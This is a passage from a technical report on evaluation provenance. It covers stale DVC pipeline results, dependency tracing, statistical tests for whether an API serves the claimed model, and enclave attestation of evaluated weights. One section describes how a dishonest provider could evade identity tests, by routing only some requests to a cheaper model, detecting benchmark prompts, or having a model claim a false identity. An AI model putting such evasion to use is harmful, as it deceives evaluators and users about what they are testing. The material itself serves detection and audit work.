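| Real undeclared dependency, but a harmless change | 22 |
| Mistake by the analysis program | 4 |

The 14 consequential changes included a rewritten system prompt for language model agents under test and a text-cleaning step that somebody had switched back on. The harmless changes were typically new helper functions and extra logging. If 35% of flagged commits are consequential, about 1.2% of all commits left a result on file that was probably wrong for the new code. The sample had only 40 commits, so the true share of flagged commits that are consequential could be from 22% to 50%, and the share of all commits from roughly 0.7% to 1.7%.

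Running the code is more convincing than judging by eye whether a change would affect the output, so they also ran some of the cases. They sampled 40 of the 124 suitable cases and ran each stage twice on the old version and once on the new. Only three cases completed all three runs and gave the same output in both old runs. The new version changed the output in one of these and left it the same in the other two. The changed case was a project that predicts which customers will leave. Its command named a settings file that the stage didn't declare, so DVC would have kept the old table even though the new version of that file added 13 features to the data.

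Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but the failures are more informative. In four cases the two old runs disagreed, so a difference in the new run would have proved nothing. In another, the stage worked on the old version and crashed on the new one, which means DVC would have kept a result from code that no longer ran. The other 32 could not be reproduced, ten of them because an undeclared file or software package was missing.

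#### How far the figures carry

The 3.3% figure probably undercounts changed inputs. The analysis program could not follow imports whose names the code computes at runtime, or detect data outside the project. It looked for configuration files in four common formats, so it would probably have missed a grading rubric in a plain text file. It also compared each commit only with the previous one, so a result that stayed stale for the next ten commits seems to count once.

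The figure may not apply to companies that release models, because many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and a commit is not a release. A careful team may also run everything from scratch before it ships. Only 22 projects had five or more stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. Their rate was 3.0%, with an interval from 0.6% to 10.3%, so popular projects could be much better or much worse than the rest. The paper is a recent preprint, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on private pipelines.

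### Cook County's property valuations

One of the projects belongs to the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The office values more than 1.8 million properties, according to Chi Hack Night's *Residential Valuation V2* (2021). The office says on its GitHub page that its data department builds predictive models to help set these values, and publishes tools to make the property system more transparent and fair.

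The office's model for houses and small residential buildings runs as a DVC pipeline, and anyone can read the code. According to the project's instructions, users start it with `dvc repro`, which runs each stage only if necessary. Until August 2024, the stages declared their data, parameters and outputs but not the scripts they ran.

On January 24, 2024, a commit titled "Boot 0 or sub-0 values from ratio stats" replaced the function pmin with pmax in one line of the evaluation script. In the programming language R, pmin(x, 1) lowers every number above 1 to 1, and pmax(x, 1) raises every number below 1 to 1. The title suggests that the line was meant to handle estimates of zero or less. Before the change, it capped every estimate at 1 instead.

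A small example shows how much this can matter. Assessors divide each estimate by the price at which the home sold, and then measure how much these ratios vary. The *coefficient of dispersion* is the average distance from the median ratio, as a percentage of the median. Take two homes that sold for $200,000 and $400,000, with estimates of $190,000 and $420,000. Their ratios are 0.95 and 1.05, the median is 1, and the coefficient is

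0.05 ÷ 1 = 5%.

If the script cuts both estimates to $1, the ratios become 1/200,000 and 1/400,000. The median is then 0.00000375 and the average distance from it 0.00000125, which gives

0.00000125 ÷ 0.00000375 ≈ 33%.

That number depends only on the sale prices, not the estimates. The office uses such statistics to check whether it values similar homes consistently and treats cheap and expensive homes alike. The evaluation stage reports them for every area and class of property.

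The new line was therefore a correction, but unless a declared input changed at the same time, `dvc repro` would have skipped the script and kept the statistics from the old line. A gate that checked the declared digests would then have accepted them. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla show only what the tool would have done. They do not claim that the office published or relied on stale numbers, and its staff may have forced a full run.

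Of the 264 commits before the office fixed its declarations, 83 would have led DVC to reuse a stale result, and the problem affected the evaluation stage 50 times. In August 2024, the maintainers added each stage's script to its dependencies, and the replay showed no stale reuse in the next 141 commits.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla regard this as an independent check on their analysis, and it partly is, since the maintainers saw the gap and closed it themselves. But the drop to zero was almost automatic, because the analysis flagged undeclared scripts and the maintainers had now declared them. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's program also follows imports only in Python, so it could have missed a helper file that one of the R scripts loads.

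### Generating the declarations automatically

People forget to declare files, so it makes sense to have software write the list. The simplest method uses the *import closure*, which is all the project files that a script imports, directly or through other files. In the earlier example, a program would read evaluate.py, find the import of metrics.py, add both files to the list, and then look for more imports in metrics.py. This method needs no test run and takes little computing time.

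Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed the same histories with several rules for deciding which stages to run again:

| Rule | Stage runs needed | Commits with stale reuse (code and configuration) | Commits with stale reuse (including environment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared dependencies only | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared, plus import closure | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared, plus import closure and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
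| Re-run everything after an unexplained change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Re-run everything after every change | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the import closure looks well worth doing. It removes 87% of the commits with stale code or configuration and adds only 1.8 percentage points more stage runs. The real benefit is probably a bit smaller, because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also used the import closure to decide which results were stale, so a rule based on it was bound to do well. The 0.4% doesn't include files that both the rule and the staleness check miss.

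*Environment files* list the libraries and other software that a project needs. They changed in 12% of commits, and we can't tell from reading the code whether a new library version will alter a result. The last column counts every such change as relevant to every Python stage, which surely exaggerates the problem. But some of these changes matter, like the pandas update that altered HELM's Entity-Matching test. Declaring the environment file would have caught that update only if the file gave an exact version. If it lists only "pandas", the installed version can change while the file stays the same, so it is better to record the digest of the container image.

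The fourth rule, a cautious fallback, is to run everything if a code, configuration or environment file that no stage declares has changed. It is easy to add to an existing pipeline, but it gives up nearly half of the savings because in most projects somebody is always editing such a file. It can also miss a change to a file that one stage declares and another reads without declaring.

Adding a missing dependency to the list does not correct an existing result. DVC's *How to Add Dependencies or Outputs* describes `dvc commit`, a command that stores the current digests of newly listed files. If a file changed after the last run, the command would mark the old result as up to date, so the safe choice is to rerun the stage.

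### Tracing what a process reads

An evaluator can also run the test once and record every file that it opens. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) describes Rattle, a tool that works this way. Programmers list only the commands to run. Rattle records which files each command reads and writes, stores their digests, and skips the command next time if none of those files has changed.

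In a test of Rattle on 35 successive versions of the text editor Vim, one version changed a file that all the compiled parts include indirectly. Vim's build rules didn't list that file, so Make rebuilt none of those parts, but Rattle detected the change. The omission did no damage that time, apparently by luck.

Tracing found this without anyone having to understand Vim's code, and it works for any programming language. It would also catch a rubric in a text file, which the import closure would not include. In a small benchmark, Rattle was 7% slower than Make on Linux and 46% slower on Windows. The slowdown is probably smaller for an evaluation, since most of the time goes into running the model rather than opening files.

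On Linux, an evaluator can try this with a standard tool called strace:

```
strace -f -e trace=open,openat,execve -o opened.txt \
  python src/evaluate.py
```

The -f option includes any programs that the script starts. The output will contain thousands of lines, mostly for system libraries that the container's digest already covers. The remaining files should all be in the record. Failed attempts to open a file are also worth checking, because a program that looks for an optional settings file will behave differently once somebody creates one.

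Tracing can miss dependencies too. Rattle's method cannot trace some programs, including many written in Go, and macOS blocks it for built-in programs. A file trace also doesn't show the values of environment variables, the type of graphics card, or what a remote service sent back. If the test uses a grader on another company's server, the trace shows at most that the script connected to that server.

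The choice of process to trace also matters, because an inference server may have loaded the weights hours before the test began, and a trace of the test script won't include them. When one long-running program handles several tasks, the evaluator has to work out which task opened each file. *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds* (2020) gives an example in which the same list of opened files is correct or faulty depending on which of two tasks opened the last files.

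A trace covers only the run that produced it. If the script reads an extra file only for French questions, a trace of an English test won't show that file. Tracing every run solves this, because each run's record then lists whatever that run used.

### Running the test in isolation

A stricter approach is to give the test only the files on its list and no network access. If a dependency is missing from the list, the test fails with an error instead of silently using whatever is on the machine. Engineers call a build that works this way *hermetic*. The attempts to re-run old pipeline stages were made without a network, and their failures revealed the missing files and packages.

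Full isolation is hard to achieve, even with tools designed for it. Hermetic builds are a main selling point of Bazel, a build tool. *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems* (Zheng, Adams and Hassan, 2024) recorded 150 million file operations while building 70 open-source projects with Bazel. None of the builds was completely hermetic, because they all used some software from the host machine, often everyday utilities such as tar and grep.

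Whether a build is isolated from the machine it runs on seems to depend largely on the default settings. Bazel's standard rules for Python use the copy of Python already on the machine, and only one of the 13 projects that used those rules had changed this. The rules for Go download a fixed version, and only one of 24 projects had switched to the machine's own copy. An evaluation team that wants isolated tests should make isolation the default in its harness, since few people will turn it on themselves.

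Using a container does not by itself guarantee that every build has the same software versions. About 29% of the projects managed some of the remaining software with containers or automated build services, but 70% of those gave no version numbers, so a new build could pick up a newer release. Zheng and colleagues measured where the software came from, not whether the differences changed any output, and many of the differences were probably harmless.

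Some evaluations can't run offline because the model or the grader runs behind an API. The evaluator can still block every address except the one the test needs and keep a copy of each response. Accidental downloads will then fail, although the evaluator still can't control the remote model.

### Re-running a sample of reused results

The remaining method is to repeat some of the tests that the software was going to skip and compare the new results with the stored ones. This can reveal any kind of missing dependency, including kinds that no tool is designed to detect.

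Suppose a team re-runs a random fraction ρ of the results it reuses. A declaration is missing one input, and that input has changed in n releases, each time making a reused result wrong. If a re-run always exposes the error, the chance that the team still hasn't found it is

(1 − ρ)ⁿ.

If 10% of results are sampled, the chance of missing the fault after n affected releases is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% after 29 releases. Sampling 20% of results lowers that number to 14, and sampling 1% raises it to 299.

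Even these numbers are optimistic if many of the changes don't affect the output, because a re-run then often won't reveal the gap. If only a share q of the changes affects the output, the chance of missing the gap after n releases is (1 − ρq)ⁿ. With the audit's figure of q = 0.35 and 10% sampling, it takes 85 releases for that chance to fall below 5%.

Few of the pipelines in the replay would ever get that far. Stale reuse occurred in about 1,257 commits (3.3% of 38,083) across 218 affected projects, or roughly six commits each. With six chances, 10% sampling finds something with a probability of

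1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

This rough estimate is close to the result of Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's simulation, in which 46% of affected projects had at least one stale result exposed.

The benefit of sampling depends heavily on what the team does after finding a missing dependency. In the simulation, 10% sampling reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by only 22% if the team just declared each missing dependency when it was found. The formula describes one gap that remains until somebody finds it, but real projects keep adding files, which create new gaps. If the team instead added the import closure to all its declarations after finding the first missing dependency, the reduction was 55%. Using the import closure from the start achieved an 87% reduction.

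A mismatch is therefore best treated as a sign that the whole list is unreliable. First, though, the team has to rule out chance, as the four pipeline stages that disagreed with themselves make clear. On a test of 1,000 items with a score near 70%, two runs of the same model at temperature 1 can differ with a standard error of up to

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2 percentage points.

A one-point gap between the stored and new scores means very little, but a six-point gap is a good reason to look for a missing dependency.

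## Identifying a model reached only through an API

An evaluator who tests a closed model through an API has no model files to hash. The provider decides which weights process each request, on which machines and with which filters, and can change any of these between requests. The evaluator can still keep records that narrow down which setup produced each response, and can run statistical tests that detect some changes.

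### What the evaluator can record

The exact model name is the most useful entry, as long as it refers to a snapshot, which isn't always clear from the name. According to Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, as are the company's other undated names from the 4.6 generation onwards. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and to release any new version under a new one.

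An alias can switch to a different model during a long evaluation. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moved aliases to a new model version within a week of its release, and it recommended dated names such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 for production. Anthropic's *Ein Modell abrufen* ("retrieve a model") explains that the company's API can return the model ID behind an alias, so an evaluator who has to use an alias should look up the ID before and after the run.

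| Item to record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot name in the request | Which release the evaluator asked for | Whether the provider served it |
| Model field in the response | Which release the provider claims to have served | Whether the claim is true |
| Backend fingerprint, a short code for the serving setup that some APIs return | That the provider reports a different setup, if the code changes | Which part changed, and any change that the code doesn't cover |
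| Endpoint, host and region | Whose machines answered | Precision and filters that the host doesn't disclose |
| Start and end of the run | Which announced changes and incidents fall within it | Changes that nobody announced |
| Full requests and responses | The exact text that went in and came out | Hidden prompts and routing |

The full log is the easiest item to skip, but it can become more valuable later. If a provider announces that some requests went to faulty servers on a particular afternoon, an evaluator who logged the time of every request can find the answers that may have been affected and rerun those requests. The logged answers also give a baseline for testing later whether the model has changed.

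None of these items gives the evaluator a value for the model's digest, M, so that field stays "unknown". The evaluator can still compute S, but here it identifies only the settings they requested, so two runs a month apart can have the same S but different weights.

### The same name on different hosts

Many models are available from several companies, and one name can refer to a different system at each. Abraham and Bucknall document several differences:

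- Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. A safety test on Azure could partly measure those filters.
- Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision.
- Groq automatically sends requests for older Llama names to newer versions.
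- Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. Somebody who wanted to repeat an old test in June could do so only on a different host.

The spelling of the name also depends on the host. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same model as claude-3-haiku-20240307 on the company's own API, anthropic.claude-3-haiku-20240307-v1:0 on Amazon Bedrock and claude-3-haiku@20240307 on Google's Vertex AI. The exact string therefore records the date and gives a clue to the host, and shortening it to "Claude 3 Haiku" loses both.

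Gateways such as OpenRouter may pick a different host for each request. The evaluator should specify the same host in every request, if the gateway allows it, and log which host handled each one.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well an outsider can use providers' own publications to connect a safety evaluation to the model in service. It has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs and retirement dates for nine companies that serve their own models, and four more questions for seven hosts.

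One rater answered the questions from public documentation and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, an access date and a quotation for each score. Where all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies independently, so the rate of agreement between raters is unknown. The Scorecard also measures only what companies disclose, so a company with excellent but unpublished internal records would get a poor score.

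Scores ranged from 8 out of 37 for Meta, whose API was partly behind a waiting list, to 23 for OpenAI. The individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or otherwise versioned names in its API | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents names that customers can use to fix a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
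| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety document | 1 of 9, partially |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company evaluated the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest figure is a cautious way to estimate risk, though it means those figures may not come from the model that customers can use.

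OpenAI's forty-page GPT-5 system card reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced which score. An auditor could make a sensible guess from the dates but couldn't confirm it.

DeepSeek has offered a model under the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and its release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months. A score for "deepseek-chat" without a date could belong to any of them. This is one of the easier cases, because a reader who has the date can look up the release in DeepSeek's notes.

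Replicate, one of the hosts, does better because it identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available under their hashes. Customers receive the hash from Replicate and can't recompute it without the files, so Abraham and Bucknall go slightly too far in arguing that an evaluator who records it can later verify that the served artefact is bit-identical to the tested one. The hash does prevent a new build from taking over an old name by accident, and Replicate's use of it shows that a commercial host can offer such identifiers. Replicate scored three out of four, the same as five other hosts, so the totals don't show this advantage.

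An outside evaluator may also need permission to run tests. Cohere's terms of service explicitly restrict benchmarking, and five of the other eight companies have broader clauses against competing products that might cover it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing and rules for when a change should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation.

### Three bugs behind unchanged names

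A provider can keep its promise about a snapshot's weights and still serve worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, under the usual model names:

- From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
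- On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A few English prompts got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors.
- A change to the code that picks each token, which Anthropic dates to both August 25 and August 26, exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. It depended on how many requests the server was processing together, among other things, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

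Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the TPU misconfiguration affected neither platform. Two evaluators who tested Sonnet 4 through different hosts on August 31 could therefore have got different results without either making a mistake.

The bad answers also came in clusters, because once a user's request reached a wrong server, their follow-ups were likely to go there too. One agent's long session could have gone badly while another's was normal. An evaluator who assumed that errors were independent would have underestimated the uncertainty in the score.

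Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, and users' complaints eventually prompted the investigation. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests, and notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on September 12 that the company had found the causes. The full account followed on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared. An evaluator should therefore check the provider's incident page again a month or two after a run.

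These details come only from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check the percentages. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Whatever the reason, a score from August 31 may not apply to Sonnet 4 in normal service.

### Why repeating a benchmark is a weak test

The obvious way to check whether a model has changed is to run the benchmark again. The trouble is that scores are noisy. Suppose a model used to score 80% and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 77%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of items needed in each of two independent runs is

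n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for those two error rates. With only 200 items per run, the score would have to fall by about 12 points to give the same chance of detection.

Three points is roughly what the worst hour of misrouting could have cost. If misrouted requests had a 60% chance of a correct answer instead of 80%, the score would have been

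0.84 × 80 + 0.16 × 60 = 76.8%.

At the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, the drop would have been 0.16 points, and detecting it would have taken nearly a million items per run.

Compression is hard to detect this way too. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several open models with their eight-bit versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when compressed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the compressed version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. The comparison is harder still if the provider doesn't reveal the temperature, because a higher temperature could also lower the score.

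Comparing two runs item by item on the same questions makes a benchmark more sensitive to differences between the models, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. The comparison still requires many questions, and a matching overall score is poor evidence that the models are the same, since two quite different models can both score 80%.

### Model equality testing

Whole answers contain much more information than marks for right and wrong. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use them to test whether an API's answers could have come from a reference model:

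1. Choose the prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the API, with the same settings. They used temperature 1 and a limit of 50 tokens.
3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Average this count over pairs of reference answers (r), pairs of API answers (a) and mixed pairs with one of each (m). Compute r + a − 2m.
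5. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "API" among the answers and compute the value again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, conclude that the two sources differ.

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of the 50 positions on average, and so do two API answers. If both sources are the same model, mixed pairs, with one answer from each source, should also agree at about 12 positions, which gives 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If mixed pairs agree at 9, the value is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. The shuffling shows whether chance could plausibly produce a value of 6.

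In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test detected the difference in a median of 77.4% of trials. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to text so that it can recognise the text later.) The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another from a pool of 13, the test always detected the swap, except within the Llama family, where it missed some pairs in about a quarter of trials.

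They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. They failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit reference, so that ordinary 16-bit serving would not count as a failure. Eleven of the 31 failed, far more than chance would explain. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is.

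A failure doesn't show whether the host compressed the model, added a watermark or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. Endpoints from Together AI, Azure and Deepinfra passed every test. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the log probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. These change slightly when almost anything about the model changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, ten times on each of two dates. They average each token's log probability at each date, then take the mean difference between the dates.

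For example, suppose three tokens average −0.4, −1.5 and −3.0 in January, and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.3 in February. The mean difference is

(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.2.

Log probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, because servers group requests into different batches. A shuffling test like the one above shows whether a difference of 0.2 is larger than this usual variation.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with alterations ranging from severe damage to a single step of extra training. In the table, *AUC* is the probability that an altered model gets a larger test value than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5.

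| Method | AUC | Cost of one sample an hour for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU, compared one by one | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its low cost. It costs 14 cents a year, so an evaluator can afford to run it continuously.

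The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. They saw none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody has confirmed any of the 37. When asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

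Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and a provider can withdraw them at any time. A provider can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On September 24, 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

### Tests based on near-ties

At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time for a given prompt. But if two tokens are practically tied, tiny numerical differences between runs determine which one it gives, so the output varies. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call prompts that produce these near-ties *border inputs*. Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the model gives only one of the two tokens.

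To find border inputs, the evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose responses don't all start with the same token. Chauvin and colleagues sampled five such prompts 50 times each as a reference and then three times each at every later check.

One prompt is not enough. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples from an unchanged model all agree with probability

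2 × (½)³ = ¼,

which would look like a broken tie. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is (¼)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

On altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached only 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One occurred because Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on January 29, according to its public changelog. The replacement is a different model with about twice as many parameters. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received the new model's answers.

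The search found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints, and the method doesn't work on the rest. It also doesn't work on reasoning models whose API hides the reasoning, because the evaluator never sees the first token.

### How identity tests fail

All these tests need a reference. For an open model, the evaluator can run the published weights. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the provider's API, so the evaluator can test whether the API's answers have changed over time, or whether a reseller's answers match the provider's. For example, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that "GPT-5" from one unofficial reseller gave answers statistically different from the official model's. But these comparisons can't show that the provider's own API serves the model described in its system card. Showing that requires evidence from the provider, such as a proof from secure hardware.

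A dishonest provider can also evade the tests. Cai and colleagues studied several ways to do it:

- The provider can send only some requests to the cheaper model. When 20% of the answers came from an eight-bit version of a large Llama model, model equality testing flagged the API no more often than its false-alarm rate of 5%.
- It can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Private prompts that resemble ordinary use make this harder.
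- It can instruct a model to claim a different identity, which defeats questions like "Who are you?" Even honest answers usually give only the family and developer, and questions about size or compression had a success rate below 5%.

Cai and colleagues also found that model equality testing detected eight-bit versions of smaller models in fewer than 20% of trials, even when every answer came from the compressed model. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4%. That median also covers watermarking and four-bit compression, but Gao and colleagues report good results for eight-bit models too. Until somebody explains the difference, an evaluator who can get the model's weights should measure the test's power on that model by compressing a copy and counting how often the test detects it.

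An exact comparison of output text can flag honest providers too. When Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts at temperature 0, the output of their local copies of two open models never exactly matched that of commercial APIs, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

A change in settings can also look like a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a substituted model in 78% of trials and a small change in temperature in only 8%. However, it also flagged a change between minimum and high reasoning effort on the same model in 61%. The test's estimate of how much traffic came from another model distinguishes substitution from a change in effort better. It averaged 0.53 for a real substitution and 0.14 for the change in effort. An evaluator who gets a flag should first confirm that both sets of answers used the same effort and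 temperature.

A pass is also weak evidence that the model is unchanged, since the test misses 23% of changes. The result applies only to the prompts and dates the evaluator sampled, and the provider could change the model an hour later.

### Wording for a result that rests on the provider's word

"Example-2 scored 71.2%" is too strong a claim if the evaluator never had the weights. The report should attribute the model's identity to the provider and limit the result to the requests that the evaluator sent. For instance:

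> Between 09:00 and 11:40 UTC on October 5, 2026, Example Lab sent 1,000 requests for example-2-20260814 to Example AI's own API. Every response named that model. Example AI states that the name refers to a fixed snapshot. Example Lab had no access to the weights and could not verify this. Of the 1,000 answers, 712 were correct.

If the evaluator also ran an identity test, the report should give its result without turning a pass into proof:

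> On October 5 and 12, Example Lab collected ten answers to each of 25 private prompts. A model equality test found no difference between the two dates' answers at the 5% level. This test can miss small changes, and it does not show which model answered.

"Verified" and "confirmed" are the wrong words for either statement. If a table has no room for the full wording, its entry could be "example-2-20260814, as served by Example AI, October 5, 2026".

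## Proving that the recorded model is the one that ran

A signature on an evaluation record identifies who made the claim, but it doesn't show that the model named in the record produced the answers. A developer testing its own closed model could run a stronger one, or make up the answers, and still sign a record that names the closed model. If the weights were public, other people could at least repeat the test.

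When the weights have to stay secret, there are two other ways to provide evidence. In a trusted execution environment, the processor signs a statement of what it loaded. This is already practical for many models, but people have to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of that trust, but it takes far more computation.

### What the processor signs

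A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor. Its memory is encrypted, so even the machine's owner, who controls the operating system, shouldn't be able to read or change what is inside. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes digests, called *measurements*, of the firmware and software it loads. The processor signs them with a key that never leaves the chip.

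In *remote attestation*, someone elsewhere requests this signed statement, checks it with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the measurements with the ones they expect. They also send a random number, which the chip includes in the statement so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

The measurements cover the software the enclave starts with, but not necessarily a model file it loads later. That software therefore has to hash the weights itself and include the digest in another signed statement.

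### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed such a system for a developer who won't share the weights and an auditor who won't share the test questions, with neither trusting the owner of the machine. It works like this:

1. An enclave starts from a public software image, creates a pair of encryption keys, and publishes an attestation with its measurements and the public key.
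2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and data, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave's software hashes what it received and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test code and the model from tampering with anything else.
4. The test code returns a single overall result. The enclave signs a statement tying the digests of the model, code and data to that result, and publishes it in a public log.
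5. Later, a user connects to another enclave, which refuses to continue if the loaded model's digest differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

An evaluator could put the statement from step 4 in an in-toto statement with M as its subject.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and limited memory forced the researchers to compress Llama 3.1 8B to four bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU), summarisation and toxic conversations. They also ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

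| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's summary puts the enclave at 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. The enclave's own figure is

5.80 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 48.

A test of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over eight minutes on the GPU, mostly because the enclave had no GPU. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine.

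The design also lets an enclave compress the full model and sign the digests of both versions. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of the compressed version as a valid approximation for the full one, and a user of the full model can receive the compressed model's score. That seems too generous, because the signed statement proves that one model came from the other but not that they behave alike. Their MMLU scores differed by more than seven points, though the GPU run also had a different context size. The result should be credited only to the compressed model's digest.

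### Linking the weights, prompt, input and output

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, wanted several parties to be able to question a language model about private documents. Evaluators can borrow their chain of attestations. Leaving out the random numbers that prevent replay, it is

A₁ = Sign(H(weights))

A₂ = Sign(H(input))

A₃ = Sign(H(system prompt, A₂, A₁, output)).

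If anybody changes the weights, A₁ changes and no longer matches A₃. The same is true of the input. The software hashes the copy of the input already in the enclave's memory, so nobody can swap the file between hashing and the run. An evaluator should add the configuration digest, S, because the chain doesn't list settings such as the temperature.

Duddu and He run two more models, each with its own attestation. One checks each answer for leaked secrets, and the other rewrites any answer that contains them. This would be useful when a claim covers a model together with its safeguards, since the chain can show which filter checked which answer.

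One study tested models with seven to nine billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 GPU in its confidential mode. Hashing the weights took about a minute, once at the start. Attestation then added at most 0.18% to the running time, and much less when the chip certified a signing key inside the enclave and the software used that key for everything afterwards. In earlier benchmarks cited by the study, running inside an enclave caused a slowdown of less than 7%. The added running time is therefore no longer a strong objection for models that fit on one GPU. According to the study, several GPUs can work together in this way, but it didn't test this.

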